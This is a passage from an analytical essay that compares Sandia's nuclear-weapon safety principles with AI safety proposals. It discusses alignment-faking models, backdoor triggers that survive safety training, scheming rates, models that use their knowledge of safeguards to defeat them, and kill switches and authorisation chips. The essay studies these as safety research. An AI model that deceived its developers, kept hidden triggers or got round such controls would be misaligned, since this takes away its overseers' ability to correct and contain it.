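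The principles are harder to apply to a furnace than to a weapon. A thermostat may light the furnace many times a day without a human decision, so its signal indicates a cold room rather than human intent. The owner also needs a repair after every permanent shutdown. Weapon designers can accept a very rare signal and an irreversible failure because a weapon is switched off for almost its whole life and nobody expects it to work after a fire.

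### The cost to reliability

Safety devices lower a weapon's reliability because every one of them has to work for the weapon to work when its users want it to. If three devices each worked 99% of the time and failed independently, all three would work only about 97% of the time.

The W47, a warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missiles, shows how much a safety device can reduce a weapon's reliability. In the mid-1960s, extensive problems with a safety mechanism from Livermore left almost no confidence that the warhead would work. Livermore tried for four years to fix the mechanism but failed, and all the warheads had to be replaced. A device can therefore make a weapon safe in accidents and still be unacceptable to the people who rely on the weapon. The W47 predates ENDS, so its failure is not evidence against strong and weak links.

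Brewer's answer is to design the weapon so that safety and reliability fail from different causes. In a strong link, for instance, the small parts that let the switch open on command can break without affecting the shutter that blocks stray energy. A broken part produces a dud, which is a military problem, but the weapon stays safe. The separation can also simplify the design, because fewer parts have to meet the safety standard. It does not recover the lost reliability, so the parts that open the switch still have to work almost every time.

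## Whether AI systems can meet the standard

Few texts on AI safety cite Sandia's principle directly. One, a researcher's forum notes on two books about nuclear weapons, suggests that measures such as strong and weak links probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions. Another, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws lessons about institutions from Peurifoy's campaign, such as the value of allies whose careers opponents cannot harm. Neither explains what a strong or weak link would be in an AI system.

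Most AI writers who invoke nuclear safety mean the safety of power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, finds that proposals for domestic safety rules borrow mainly from the regulation of nuclear power and other high-risk industries. One such proposal, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below preset thresholds. Like Walske's limits, these thresholds leave open how engineers would show that they had met them.

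### Engineering a system that nobody can specify

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, asks for a similar standard without mentioning Sandia. His essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He explains that engineers who build a spacecraft sensor know what it should do and what conditions it will meet. They also have a model that predicts the sensor's behaviour from the properties of its parts, and they compare those predictions with data from many tests to find anything the model left out.

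Byrnes then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. An AGI that did comparable work would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could write its specification either. Yet Byrnes considers this kind of engineering essential, because developers cannot rehearse the moment when such systems first have a chance to seize power irreversibly. His former colleagues likewise could not test their part of the Parker Solar Probe inside the sun's corona, and it worked the first time. He suspects that a specification for AGI would have to describe its motives instead of its actions, and says nobody knows how to write one.

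Byrnes is describing equipment that must work. Sandia's standard requires less, since a weapon in a fire has to stay safe but doesn't have to work, and its designers need to specify only the outcomes they want to prevent. One reader replied with a similar point, citing the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Under those methods, designers list the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them, then keep the system out of those conditions. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, they make sure it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm.

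Byrnes had partly answered this by arguing that a capable AI could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions, and that nobody can build one that reliably obeys the spirit of even a single prohibition. This is a good argument against rules that the AI must interpret and follow, but a weaker one against barriers that work whether or not the AI cooperates, such as those that form an exclusion region.

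Other readers proposed starting with narrow tasks and making an AI system succeed at each 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. Sandia's engineers faced the same problem when they asked what they could learn about one kind of fire from tests in another.

Another suggestion was redundancy, in which a second AI agent checks the first one's work. If each agent behaved as its developers intended 99.9% of the time and their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million times. Sandia uses the same arithmetic for two safety subsystems. But if both agents are copies of one model, they have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

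### What would have to be true of AI

Sandia's method depends on several conditions that weapons largely satisfy. The first is a clear definition of the outcome to prevent, which for a weapon is a nuclear yield above a stated size. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from the University of York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss a common definition of an AI catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a flaw in a model's goals counts as a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who decides. Engineers also can't work out from such a definition what to build. A narrower outcome, such as a model's weights leaving a particular building, is easier to design against, but preventing it would stop only some of the possible catastrophes.

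The design also needs a property that prevents the outcome, preferably without detecting anything. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends fail-safe design for software built on language models, in which the software goes into a safe state, such as handing control to a person, if an anomaly occurs. This is an active safeguard because something must first detect the anomaly, whereas a weak link melts without any detection. The safe state may also be unclear. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that operators can return a nuclear plant to safety by shutting it down, and that many reactor safeguards built on such physical properties transfer poorly to AI. Shutting down one copy of a model does not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

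*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues for building safety into the model. Early reactors relied on added devices to control a dangerous design, and Chernobyl showed that such devices could fail. The paper therefore proposes teaching a model values and abilities together, partly by rewriting its training text as the experiences of a single narrator. Brewer, who ranks inherent safety above passive and active safeguards, would approve of the aim. However, this training produces a tendency toward safe behavior, and nobody can yet identify the parameter in the finished model that keeps it safe.

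Even if developers found such a property, they would still need a law that predicted its effect. According to Weaver, passive features let Sandia claim a risk of one in a million without underground nuclear tests and with only limited testing of other kinds. Physics describes how a computer chip works, but engineers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will respond to a situation unlike its training data.

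Sandia has faced this difficulty in its own work. Smith, Martinez and colleagues at the laboratory write that machine-learning models are often black boxes and that evaluating them is a gap in current testing practice. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (2021), also from the laboratory, adds that Sandia's applications require extrapolation beyond the available data. After five years of research, Sandia was still working towards a certification process for AI, according to *A Systems Perspective on Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a talk announcement from INCOSE, a systems engineering society.

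Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, may eventually supply some of the missing theory. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of a model's computation in terms of its neurons can be about as compact as one that uses sparse autoencoders. Researchers had generally assumed that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts, and they trained these extra networks to separate them.

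This finding makes it easier to identify what a part of a model does, and "identifiable" is the first term in Donnell's definition of predictability. But it does not show how the parts will behave together on untested inputs. The Walleye warhead's circuit diagram was also accurate but did not show the dangerous paths.

### Shared failures and intelligent adversaries

AI developers often defend their systems with several layers of protection, hoping that one will hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether the layers would fail independently. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure and each sufficient on its own to keep the system safe. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is:

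0.1¹⁰ = 1/10,000,000,000

If the failures always occur together, the chance that all ten techniques fail is still one in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Even a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten at once makes the total risk at least 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current practice: training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. By their analysis, five of the seven conditions threaten all three:

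- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

The overlap exists largely because all three techniques adjust a model that gained most of its abilities from the same kind of initial training. Sandia's engineers would recognise this shared training as a common cause of failure.

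Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and does not depend on people being able to judge the model's answers. But both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model.

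Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, avoids most of the shared weaknesses. It is the closest of the seven to inherent safety, since a system with no goals has no reason to deceive anyone. Dung and Mai warn that goals might emerge anyway in a sufficiently capable system. They also warn that Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future. Companies would have a strong incentive to use something else, much as the Navy could not accept a safe warhead that did not work.

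Dung and Mai stress that the comparison is exploratory, and its verdicts are judgements, not measurements. It still rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. Brewer recommends that engineers test a claim of independence by naming the differences that explain why accidentally producing one signal does not help to remove the protection another feature provides. An AI developer would have to explain why a model that had learned to fool human raters would be no better at fooling an AI rater. This will be hard to explain if both ratings reward answers that merely look good. Brewer concedes that independence is difficult to establish even in a weapon, because a weapon, like an AI system, is designed to carry out specific goal-directed behaviour.

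The most important difference from a weapon accident is that an AI system's safeguards may come under deliberate attack. A unique signal protects a weapon in a fire because damaged circuits are very unlikely to produce the right pattern. People trying to bypass a model's safety training can keep changing their requests until something works, and a model that was hiding its aims could use its knowledge of the safeguards to defeat them.

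Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a "backdoor", a hidden tendency to misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove it. Like a weapon's unique signal, the trigger is a pattern that unlocks dangerous behaviour and is unlikely to occur by chance, but here that rarity hides the danger from ordinary tests. Someone who knows the trigger can produce it at will, so its rarity in tests can't be used to estimate how often it will appear in use. A probability of one in a million per accident describes a population of accidents, and no such figure applies when an opponent chooses the conditions.

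### Proofs about programs and about the world

Some researchers hope to defeat even an intelligent adversary with mathematical proof. *Provably Safe Systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, propose formal verification, which deduces guarantees from fully specified rules. Engineers would write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a precise definition of safety, then prove that the AI system meets that definition. Like Sandia's method, this would base safety on known laws rather than on the system's record in tests.

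In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, where harm occurs. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This could guarantee against flaws in the program, but not against a failed landing or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

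Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To prove that a new virus is harmless, engineers would have to predict its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed data about its initial state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

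A commenter called this a straw man, because the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Defenders of formal verification add that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design systems to be verifiable from the start. Sandia's experience supports this point, since its 1972 report recommended shrinking the part of a weapon that had to behave predictably.

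The defenders also argue that physicists already have a complete theory of matter at everyday energies. This helps less than it seems to, because Sandia's engineers can measure a melting temperature without deriving it from particle physics, and a theory of particles doesn't provide a usable definition of harm to society. Harm is hard to specify even in software. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would need an exact description of every database it might reach.

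The defenders expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as a mathematician with a doctorate by 2026, and since 2024 AI systems have proved famous open problems in a form that computers can check. This weakens Dickson's claim that advances in AI would come too late to help, because the labour of writing proofs was a major obstacle. But most of Dickson's objections concern the model of the world and the definition of harm, which are still missing.

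In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way to avoid verifying a neural network. An automated process studied a network that had learned to add numbers, wrote ordinary code to do the same job, and proved that the code would add any numbers correctly. People could then run the code in place of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it is unclear how many useful abilities can be rewritten in this way. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because developers who limited themselves to such tools could not compete with generally capable AI.

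### Barriers around the model

A more modest plan would apply the standard to the hardware and buildings around a model and assume nothing about the model. One reply to Byrnes suggests limiting the electricity and computing power available to an AI system, and building an off-network switch that cuts the power to its data centre. Engineers understand circuit breakers far better than they understand neural networks, and can test them cheaply.

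This switch falls short of Sandia's principles because it is an active safeguard, which works only if a person notices the danger and acts in time. Proposals for provably safe hardware include a more passive version, a chip that works only for a limited period. If the chip needed a fresh authorisation every day, it would stop by default, much as a spring holds a gas valve shut. The model would then stop even if nobody had detected misbehaviour, but if the people in charge had not noticed it by the next renewal, they might renew the authorisation and let the model keep running.

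The other principles would apply too. The building could isolate the model from outside networks. The authorisation could be a coded message that the model cannot produce. Engineers would store no part of the message's secret inside the system, following Brewer's warning about weapons. Hardware that erased its keys when someone tampered with it would provide a form of inoperability.

Such barriers could meet much of the standard for a narrow claim, such as "this model cannot run on these chips without authorisation". They would give less support to the wider claim that the model is safe. A weapon spends almost its whole life switched off, but a model is useful only while it runs and its output reaches people. Even if an engineer blocks a network cable, a persuasive message or flawed code can still get out in the model's ordinary answers. The barriers also don't protect anyone from a model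 running on someone else's hardware.

The most promising uses are therefore those with a narrow output that people can check. One reader of Byrnes's essay gives the example of a very capable AI that only produces mathematical proofs. A separate, simple program can check each proof, so mathematicians do not have to trust the AI. This kind of checking would not work for an AI that runs a company, because no program can check whether a business decision is safe.

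### What developers argue now

Several AI companies have adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers use the name but have dropped much of the substance. A developer typically tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

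Their criticism is close to Sandia's view that testing cannot make a weapon safe, but they propose a different remedy, in which developers record hazards from the start, reduce each one, and state who accepts the remaining risk. They doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, and accept reasoned judgement where measurement is impossible. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher, arguing that the AI safety field has redefined terms such as "safety case" to justify claims that nobody can verify.

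On the available figures, AI practice is far from the weapon standard. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which used a new training method to cut the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a large improvement, but 1% is still 10,000 times Walske's limit for accidents. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a rate in chosen tests and the other is a limit on the probability of catastrophe in an accident.

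Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more of its reasoning than most companies. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In a February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was also very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument with access to unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Sandia's independent assessors are supposed to make this kind of challenge, since a conclusion can be correct and still lack a sound argument.

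Other safety arguments rest on what a model cannot do. Feakins and colleagues discuss a template by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that a developer could use to argue that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. They object that the template gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why the evidence supports that claim.

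A model's limited capability protects people in roughly the way that leaving out the nuclear capsule made the earliest bombs safe. The weapons laboratories gave up that protection when they built sealed weapons, and AI developers lose some of theirs with each more capable model. A bomber crew could check whether the capsule was in the bomb, but a developer can only infer from a model's failures on tests that it lacks an ability.
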